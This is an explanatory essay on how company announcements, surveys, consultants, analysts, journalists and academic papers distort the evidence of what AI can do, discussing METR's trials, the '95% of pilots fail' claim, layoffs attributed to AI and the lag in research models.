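| Worker who uses the tool | Looks up to date, meets a usage target | Avoids extra work, blame or replacement |
| Manager who chose it | Credit, a bigger budget | A lower price when the contract comes up for renewal |
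| Executive who promised savings | A bonus, patient investors | An excuse to cancel a predecessor's project |
| Investor | A higher price for shares already owned | A lower price for shares they want to buy |

Companies usually don't announce that a project has failed, because the manager would have to admit to a bad choice and the executive to a broken promise. The law seldom requires them to report a failure too small to matter to shareholders. Suppose that 200 companies each try an AI system and 50 succeed. If half of the successful companies publicise their results and 2% of the others do, the public hears of 25 successes and three failures. Even if every report is true, AI appears to work 89% of the time, when the true rate is 25%.

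Even true claims by executives can make AI look better than it is. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That figure measured the quantity of work, but in 2025 Klarna's chief executive conceded that the company's focus on cost had lowered the quality of its customer service, and said it would recruit people again. Salesforce's chief executive said in 2025 that AI had helped reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a claim that also advertised the AI customer service agents Salesforce sells. According to Axios, executives have since become more careful, because investors want proof that AI spending pays off and employees don't want to hear that they are replaceable.

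*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which companies track employees' use of AI and penalise those who don't use up their quota of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. A worker can meet the quota by having an agent reread a large file or write a report that nobody needs. The company pays for the tokens and can then tell investors that nearly all its staff use AI. It is unclear how many workers do this, since they have no reason to admit it and the managers responsible for the quota have little reason to look.

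### Workers who hide their use

A worker who finishes a day's work in an hour with AI may be given more to do, or may reveal that the team needs fewer people. Colleagues may also think less of the work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments in which people expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and others did judge AI users more harshly.

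Surveys suggest that employees commonly hide their use of AI. In a 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53% worried that using it made them look replaceable.

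These figures are unreliable. They may count trivial omissions, such as not mentioning that a chatbot tidied up an email, and miss people who hide their AI use from surveys too. Microsoft sells AI tools for offices and KPMG sells advice about them, so both benefit if employers worry about unofficial use. The surveys also don't measure how much useful work employers are unaware of. Still, an executive who sees only the official tools could easily underestimate what AI is doing in the company.

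### Layoffs blamed on AI

US employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give for cuts. By the firm's count, total announced cuts fell 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The share attributed to AI therefore rose from about 5% to 21%, while cuts attributed to all other reasons fell by about half.

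An employer that cites AI for job cuts may mean that AI already does the work, that it soon will, or that the company needs the money to pay for AI. It may also want a more flattering explanation than weak sales or past overhiring. Only the first of these is evidence of what AI systems can do. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists job cuts from the first quarter of 2026, including about 30,000 at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon and 11,000 at Dell. It notes that almost all the companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason, which could cover any of these explanations.

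The researcher Mark Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to produce one. Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements by listed US companies and found that some had laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it.

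Employers cite AI far less on official forms than in layoff announcements. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. The form is a poor test, though, because the state did not change the underlying law, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. The form also leaves unclear what counts as automation and whether a contributing cause is enough. Ticking the box invites attention from unions and politicians and does nothing to impress investors. Employers probably cite AI too often in announcements and too rarely on the form.

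Connecticut's stricter rules took effect in October 2026. California's will follow in July 2027, requiring employers to say if AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state will publish the totals every quarter.

In Gallup data reported in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026), only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. Workers may not know the real reason, but this figure conflicts less with Challenger's 21% than it seems to, because Challenger counts only announced cuts, which are a small part of all layoffs. In recent years, official statistics have put US layoffs and discharges at roughly 1.7 million a month, or nearly 19 million over eleven months. The 142,393 cuts that employers linked to AI would be less than 1% of that.

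There is some direct evidence that employers use AI as an excuse for layoffs. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, describes a survey by Resume.org, a commercial careers site, in which 59% of 1,000 hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. These managers may have been emphasising a real factor rather than inventing one. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has also said that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman has an interest in saying so, since it shifts the blame from AI to the people who buy it.

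Ma's team found that the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero, although shares in a few companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped. This weakens the case that companies profit from blaming AI, but executives may still hope that investors will reward them for it.

Hiring data are better evidence that AI is reducing employment than layoff counts, which miss people who were never hired. *Attention Asymmetry* cites research finding that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by up to 16% since generative AI became widespread, and that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs had fallen by 14%. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of these declines.

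The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports what employers in one region said. In August, 4% of service firms that used AI said they had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) see no wave of AI layoffs yet but expect larger effects after 2027.

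On this evidence, most layoffs companies have blamed on AI probably had other main causes or were based on what executives expected AI to do. A growing minority probably did happen because AI had taken over some of the work.

### Sincere reports that are wrong

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

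The developers had nothing to gain by exaggerating, but a manager who trusted their estimates would have recorded that AI saved a fifth of their time when it made the work take a fifth longer. In an August 2025 note, METR (2025) said the lesson that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their speed was much more robust than the lesson that "AI slows down developers". Many people quoted the slowdown anyway, and some still do, although the tools in the trial are now far out of date.

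METR had trouble updating the result. Its second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI helped.

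The bigger problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Developers expected AI to help most on the missing tasks, so leaving those tasks out probably lowered the estimate. If all tasks were equally long, developers held back one in five, and AI would have halved the time on those, a measured saving of 4% would correspond to a true saving of about 13%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a 20% speed-up, using assumptions that its author deliberately chose to err on the high side.

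METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, complains that people cite METR's follow-up study as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure was the estimate for ten people, and those citing it left out the uncertainty interval.

With trials harder to run, METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. This gap is plausible because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. Even a real threefold speedup in coding frees up only about 13% of the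 week for someone who spends a fifth of their week coding.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

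### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The most repeated statistic about AI failing in business comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project. The report's summary says that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" on generative AI, but the report is much less precise than that number suggests.

The report drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies. If the 5% that succeeded came from the 52 organisations, that is about three organisations, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The report described its figures as directionally accurate and based on interviews rather than company accounts.

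The definition of success changes from one passage to another. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a sentence in which 5% of pilots are "extracting millions in value" and the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saves $300,000 a year fits neither description. A project can also help staff a good deal even if no one can find the benefit in the company's accounts.

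The denominator matters even more. *State of AI Report by MIT*, a summary by the consultancy Rossman Partners, gives figures for enterprise-grade systems, which are built or adapted for a particular business. It reports that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot got the system into production, and the 80% that ran no pilot could not have had one fail. Many more organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots. The report also found that workers at over 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work, so "zero return" would be an odd description even if the companies' accounts showed no gain.

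NANDA develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Its report attributed the failures largely to tools that didn't remember or learn from feedback. It recommended agents that do, and listed NANDA's own framework among the foundations for them. A high failure rate for existing tools therefore strengthened the case for NANDA's technology. Few of the people who repeated the figure mentioned this conflict of interest, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

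News coverage made things worse. On 18 August 2025, Fortune (2025) said the research was based on 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, which doesn't match the report. Three days later, another Fortune article (2025) said investors had read the report as an indictment of AI as a whole and sold shares. That was not quite what the research had found, since the report attributed success more to how companies used AI than to the quality of the models.

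### What business surveys show

Larger surveys give a better picture, although they too rely on what companies say. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises the US Census Bureau's survey, which reaches hundreds of thousands of businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

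| Survey | Firms using AI | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to February 2026 | About 18% | Employment up at 2.3%, down at 2.0%, unchanged at 95.7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | 69% | No effect on employment or productivity over three years at nine in ten |
| New York Fed, August 2026 | 61% of service firms, 51% of manufacturers | Layoffs at 4% of service firms using AI, none at manufacturers |

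The adoption rates differ so much partly because the surveys ask different questions. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and the New York Fed asks about the previous six months. When the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function, measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18%. A writer can therefore describe AI as rare or nearly universal by choosing which survey to cite, without misquoting anything.

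The finding that nine in ten firms saw no effect does not confirm the 95% claim, because the two measure different things. Yotzov and colleagues asked about effects on whole firms over three years, not whether particular projects had worked. For much of that period, AI was far weaker than it is now, and many of the firms barely used it. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and in the New York Fed's survey, the median service firm with AI had only 17% of its workers using it. If each of those workers produced 10% more, the firm's output would rise by 1.7%, which an executive could easily miss among ordinary changes in sales.

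The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts are much smaller than the threefold gains in METR's survey, but those came from technical workers describing their own tasks.

Some firms may hide their gains from AI so that rivals don't copy their methods and customers don't ask for lower prices. A law firm that bills by the hour, for example, won't want to advertise that it now drafts contracts in half the time. Such secrecy is hard to document, but it probably explains little of what these surveys found, because a firm can report a gain in a confidential survey without revealing it to rivals. Workers may also be using AI without telling their employers, which is harder to rule out because the executives who answer the surveys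 may not know about it.

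## How do consultants, market analysts and journalists distort the picture?

Executives, investors and the public get much of their information about AI from consultants, market analysts and journalists, few of whom test the systems themselves. They more often leave out the conditions that came with a number, or pick the number that suits the people who pay them, than invent results, which they seldom do. Stock analysts have mostly gained from optimism, while consultants and journalists can also make money from bad news.

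### Consultants sell the forecast and the remedy

Consulting firms charge companies for advice on how to respond to change, so an estimate that makes the change look large also helps sell the advice. In *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), McKinsey estimated that the technology could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, or about 2.6% to 4.4% of world output at the time. The firm listed 63 ways for companies to use generative AI, in areas such as customer service and programming, and added up what each could be worth. The total assumes that companies have already adopted these uses, and it is not a forecast for any particular year.

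The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks making up about 20% of the economy, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within the decade, and that it would cut the cost of each by 14.4% on average:

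0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

If companies used AI for all of the affected tasks, the same formula would give about 2.9%, which is within McKinsey's range. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, so the match is partly luck. But it suggests that the difference between them comes less from assumptions about what AI can do than from assumptions about how much companies will use it. A consultant who quotes the trillions as a forecast leaves out the most important assumption, which is how much companies will use AI.

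Acemoglu's 23% is also questionable because it came from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a specialised system. A general chatbot is much cheaper to adopt. Both estimates were also based on evidence about models that are now far out of date.

Analysts can sell scepticism too. In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. It accused many vendors of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were "real". The press release doesn't name the 130 or explain how Gartner identified them. It also doesn't give the total number of vendors, so the genuine share could be 6.5% (if there were 2,000 vendors) or 1.4% (if there were 9,000). News outlets still repeated the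 figure, including Cyprus Mail in *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025).

The only survey in the release is a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar, 61% of whom said their organisation had invested in agents. People who attend a webinar on a technology are probably more interested in it than most, and the poll did not ask about cancelled projects. Gartner also gave no cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, so readers can't tell whether a 40% cancellation rate is unusually bad.

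In the same release, Gartner predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions, up from none in 2024, and that a third of business software would include agents. It then promoted a client report on avoiding failure with agents, a free guide to seizing the opportunity, and five conferences. Executives would have a reason to buy whether they feared wasting money or falling behind.

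Gartner's judgment may still have been right. The firm talks to many buyers and vendors, and the cases of AI washing show that relabelling was a real problem. But its senior analyst's explanation, that models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own, was about the models of mid-2025. Models can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, so anyone who repeats that explanation needs newer evidence. Anyone who repeats the MIT NANDA claim about failed pilots, which also gave executives a reason to seek help, needs newer evidence too.

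### Optimism and analysts' careers

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares. Enthusiastic research helps the houses earn commissions on clients' trades. It also helps the banks that own many of these houses earn fees for selling companies' new shares.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied whether optimism helps analysts' careers. They compared the forecasts of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 US brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 with the analysts' later moves to more or less prestigious employers. The most accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and the least accurate were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who issued many forecasts above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

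These figures are relative, so if 10% of ordinary analysts moved up over some period, 19% of comparable optimists would have. Hong and Kubik could not observe pay, and optimists may have differed from their colleagues in other ways that employers valued.

Two further results are better explained by the conflict of interest than by chance differences between analysts. When an analyst's employer had handled a company's share sale, accuracy mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the internet boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the preceding decade, and there was somewhat weaker evidence that optimism mattered more.

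*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* found that analysts who forecast banks' earnings favoured banks that might later hire them. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank was relatively high and their last relatively low, which gave the bank an easy target to beat. This bias was stronger after a 2003 settlement between US regulators and large investment banks separated research from banking more strictly. The more biased analysts were also more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

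Analysts also want access to executives. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts bias their forecasts to win favour with managers and learn more from them, whether or not the analysts' employer has an investment banking business.

An analyst who covers an AI developer has similar reasons to please its managers, particularly if the analyst's bank is selling the developer's shares. The studies don't show that today's forecasts for AI companies are too high. A revenue forecast also isn't an estimate of capability, because how well a product sells doesn't reliably reflect how good it is. Investors should be most wary when an analyst cites expected sales as evidence of what the technology can do.

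### Where exaggeration in the news begins

Journalists who cover AI depend on developers for interviews, early access to models and news of launches. Press releases also save reporters time when they have several stories due. The best evidence on how press releases shape stories comes from health news, because researchers can compare each story with both the press release and the scientific paper.

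Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the underlying papers and 668 news stories. They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's, and conclusions about humans from animal or cell research that went beyond the paper's.

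| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes inferred from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Judging by the number of stories in each group, roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. The rest made stronger claims than the university's release had. The study is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may lead both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help draft the releases and have to approve them.

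Exaggeration did not clearly win more coverage. Among press releases about correlations, 57% of those that overstated causation got into the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Releases with a caveat about causation were covered at least as often as those without one, though few had any. Press offices therefore probably lose little coverage by including caveats.

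Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study, under the same title, using press releases from 2014 and 2015. Exaggeration in the releases was again linked to exaggeration in the news for claims about causes and conclusions about humans, but not for advice. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), the same group reported that overstated claims about causes had become less common. Universities may have learned from the earlier research, though other changes could also explain the decline.

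AI reporters often have less to check a claim against than health reporters do. A university press release about a health study usually describes a paper that other scientists have already reviewed. When a developer launches a model, its own announcement may be the only account of the results available to a reporter on deadline.

### From a paper to a headline

Coverage of one medical study shows how headlines drop a paper's qualifications. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital tested a preview version of o1, OpenAI's 2024 model, on several kinds of medical reasoning. In one experiment, they gave o1 and two doctors the written records of 76 emergency patients at three stages of care (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*). At triage, the first stage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for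 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors (TechCrunch, *In Harvard study, AI offered more accurate diagnoses than emergency room doctors*).

That is about 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the doctors. If o1 and the better doctor had each assessed a separate group of 76 patients, o1's lead of 12 percentage points would have had a margin of error of about 15 points. The real margin is probably smaller because everyone assessed the same patients, but a difference of nine patients is still not much evidence. The study, as quoted by TechCrunch, describes o1 as "nominally better than or on par" with the doctors.

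Kristen Panthagani, an emergency physician who writes as youcanknowthings, pointed out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the two doctors compared with o1 specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Each answer was a list of up to five possible diagnoses, whereas an emergency doctor's first task is to find out whether the patient has something that could soon kill them. By the time patients were admitted to hospital, there was no difference between o1 and the doctors. Emergency staff had also written the records that o1 read.

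*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), an early version of the paper, made the boldest claim. Its abstract described superhuman abilities in every experiment. When the journal Science published the study on 30 April 2026, the word "superhuman" was gone. The new abstract, reproduced by MedicalBrief, concluded that such models had "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and called for trials with patients. In describing the emergency experiment, neither abstract gave the number of patients or the doctors' specialty, so anyone who read only the abstract missed two important qualifications.

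The press release went a little further than the abstract by dropping the word "most". In it, one of the lead researchers said they had tested the model "against virtually every benchmark" and that it had beaten earlier models and the doctors. Another member of the team told NPR, the US public radio network, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." The model had been tested on real patients' records, but nobody had used it to treat those patients.

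Headline writers then described the two internists as doctors in general or as emergency doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) compared o1's 67% with "55% for physicians", leaving out the weaker doctor. Because this made the model's lead look smaller, the omission seems to be due to haste rather than exaggeration. Fortune headlined a story by Angelo (2026) with the claim that AI "can now out-diagnose physicians in the ER" and the quotation "We're already at the ceiling". The article itself identified the doctors as internists. The word "now" was also odd, because the model was well over a year old and developers had released much stronger ones.

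According to a comment under Panthagani's post on youcanknowthings, NPR corrected its headline, and TechCrunch changed its own and added Panthagani's criticism to the story. Michigan Public now carries the NPR story as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a headline that no longer specifies emergency doctors. From the start, Smithsonian Magazine's full headline included the qualification that the result did not mean computers would replace clinicians.

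Coverage of a Microsoft diagnostic system left out a different condition. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced for the company that the system had diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that the 21 doctors, who scored 19.9%, were generalists and that Microsoft did not let them use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues or specialists. The comparison may be a fair test of unaided reasoning, but it is weak evidence of how the system compares with a doctor at work.

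After a journal published the research, International Business Times UK (2026) ran a headline about Microsoft's claim that the system diagnoses patients better than real doctors do, and mentioned only in the summary that the study was a simulation. Fox News disclosed this in its headline, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), by including the word "simulated".

### Clicks, speed and tone

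Websites can test which headlines attract readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments in which the American site Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The main analysis covered 12,448 experiments and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

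The effect is small. One more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or 32 more clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared. A large publisher might still find that worthwhile. Upworthy published general news in an unusually emotional style, so the effect may differ for AI stories on other sites.

Negative wording can also push estimates of AI in either direction. "AI threatens millions of jobs" and "AI fails at simple office work" are both negative, but the first implies that AI is very capable and the second that it isn't. Journalists have an incentive to write about danger or failure rather than modest improvements.

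Studies of the tone of AI coverage have the same limitation, and their results vary. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports less hype than critics had assumed in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, but also repeated suggestions that the advance of AI was inevitable.

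Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published in the year to June 2022. The overall tone was cautious, but it was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers, as one would expect if access to companies shapes coverage. But reporters may tend to quote only the company when a story is minor good news, so the pattern doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone.

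The largest recent comparison is *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), which used two AI models to extract the implied lesson of 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, dated between January 2022 and September 2024. About 8,900 of the articles were about AI, and the rest served as a comparison. North American stories about AI were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a lesson about caution. The gap shrank to 5 points after accounting for the more negative tone of the North American articles.

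North American news was less negative about AI than about other subjects. The estimated chance that an article was negative was 33% for AI articles and 41% for the comparison articles. In the other regions, the chance for AI articles was at most 15%. The gloomy AI news that an American reader notices therefore mainly reflects how American newspapers cover everything. The study measured tone, not accuracy, so it can't show which region's readers better understood what AI could do.

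Hasty reporting probably makes coverage of AI less accurate than pessimism does. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says that journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value. The journalism professor Marisa Porto adds that news outlets rarely return to a product to find out whether it worked as promised. TNW's correction of its ARC-AGI-3 coverage was an exception, but corrections usually reach fewer people than the launch story.

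Reporters have also exposed some of the most serious misreporting, including Nate's hidden human workers and Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. For such stories, reporters have to find sources inside companies or test products themselves, and a newsroom that publishes a rewritten announcement every few hours has little time for either.

### Publishers with a stake of their own

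Many publishers now have a direct financial interest in AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and agreed to license its work to Amazon in 2025. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in 2024, and The Washington Post signed one in 2025. Vicsek and colleagues studied these three newspapers, but over a period before the lawsuit and the agreements. Repeating the study on newer articles could show whether the newspapers' coverage changed, but it would be hard to tell whether these interests were the cause, because ChatGPT also changed the subject so much.

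It is unclear whether these interests lead publishers to overstate or understate AI's capabilities. A publisher with a licensing deal gains if its AI partner prospers. A publisher suing an AI company may want to portray AI as a powerful rival that takes its readers, or as a machine that copies other people's work inaccurately. Reporters may also know little about the contracts and care more about their own reputations.

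Some outlets disclose these interests. The New York Times mentions its lawsuit in many articles about OpenAI, and Vox Media tells readers about its agreement with the company. Disclosure is less common in other fields. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* found that online medical stories generally conveyed a study's conclusions accurately but seldom mentioned the researchers' conflicts of interest or the study's limitations. When a story's conclusions differed from the study's, the story always overstated the findings.

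The evidence that disclosure helps readers is mixed. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When the experimenters disclosed this, those advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the warning gave them permission, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A journalist with no personal stake differs from those advisers, but a reader who learns that a newspaper is suing OpenAI has a harder problem than the guessers, who at least knew that the advice was likely to be too high.

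## Why do academic studies often describe weaker AI than exists?

A journalist can report a study faithfully and still mislead readers if the study tested an old or cheap model. Academic papers take months or years to appear, and developers release stronger models in the meantime. Many authors also draw conclusions about "AI" from tests of a single model. The evidence that research lags behind is strong, but estimates of how far vary widely.

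### Bowman's warning

Bowman (2021) gave the first full account of the problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Bowman mainly objected that researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds systems to handle text, cited the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones.

Jia and Liang (2017) showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could confuse systems that answered questions about it. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Years later, other researchers still cited this result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems". But on one version of the test, a 2019 model scored 69%, up from 39% for the best of the original systems, roughly halving the error rate. Bowman knew of no results for the best models of 2021, so the claim was out of date by an unknown amount.

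Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. Five studied only BERT, a model from 2018, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could usually have run the same analysis on DeBERTa with little extra work.

Other researchers misread tests for which people wrote questions and kept only the ones a chosen model got wrong. That model scores zero however good it is, so its score doesn't measure its ability. Some authors also stretched a philosophical argument, that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, into a claim about how well models perform.

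Bowman thought underclaiming could backfire on researchers who wanted to prevent harm. A company that sees an AI system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings that the system is biased. Underclaiming also leaves governments and the public less prepared for stronger systems.

Bowman presented underclaiming largely as a well-meant reaction to hype. One reader of a draft replied that academics also underclaim in many fields without hype, for ordinary career reasons. A new method looks better if the old one looks bad, and a paper looks more important if it solves an unsolved problem. Some of the papers Bowman criticised had cited the 2017 result while presenting their own solution to the problem it reported, which suggests a motive other than fighting hype. Others had probably copied a familiar citation without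 checking it. Bowman largely agreed, but noted that a growing share of papers only analyse existing models and have no new method to promote.

### Measuring the lag

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined a much larger body of research in *Frontier Lag*. They searched an academic database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. They then used an AI model to select the 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result. Two people checked a sample of the AI's judgments.

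To compare models, they used Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper they calculated:

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. The best public model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year. Readers see the results later still, and the median gap measured from the publication date is 14.84 points, or about 14 months.

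Readers often can't see this gap from the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested, and that this was becoming more common. Many models can now reason step by step before answering, and users can often turn this reasoning on or off, but only 21.2% of the full texts on such models stated whether it was on. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may therefore be unable to find out whether the model tested was a leading one or a cheap one with its reasoning switched off.

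The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the rest tested 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. This may be because authors who report dates are more careful in general and choose newer models, but the assumed delay may also be too short. With an assumed delay of a year, the median gap for the whole sample would be 3.83 points, because the best public model was weaker at the earlier date.

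Vague model names add more uncertainty. About 1,900 papers gave their main model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. If all of these papers had used the best version available at the time, the median gap would be 2.21 points. That assumption is too generous. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 75 of these papers that ran their tests after GPT-4o's release and named the version in their full text, and 46 had used a version older than GPT-4o.

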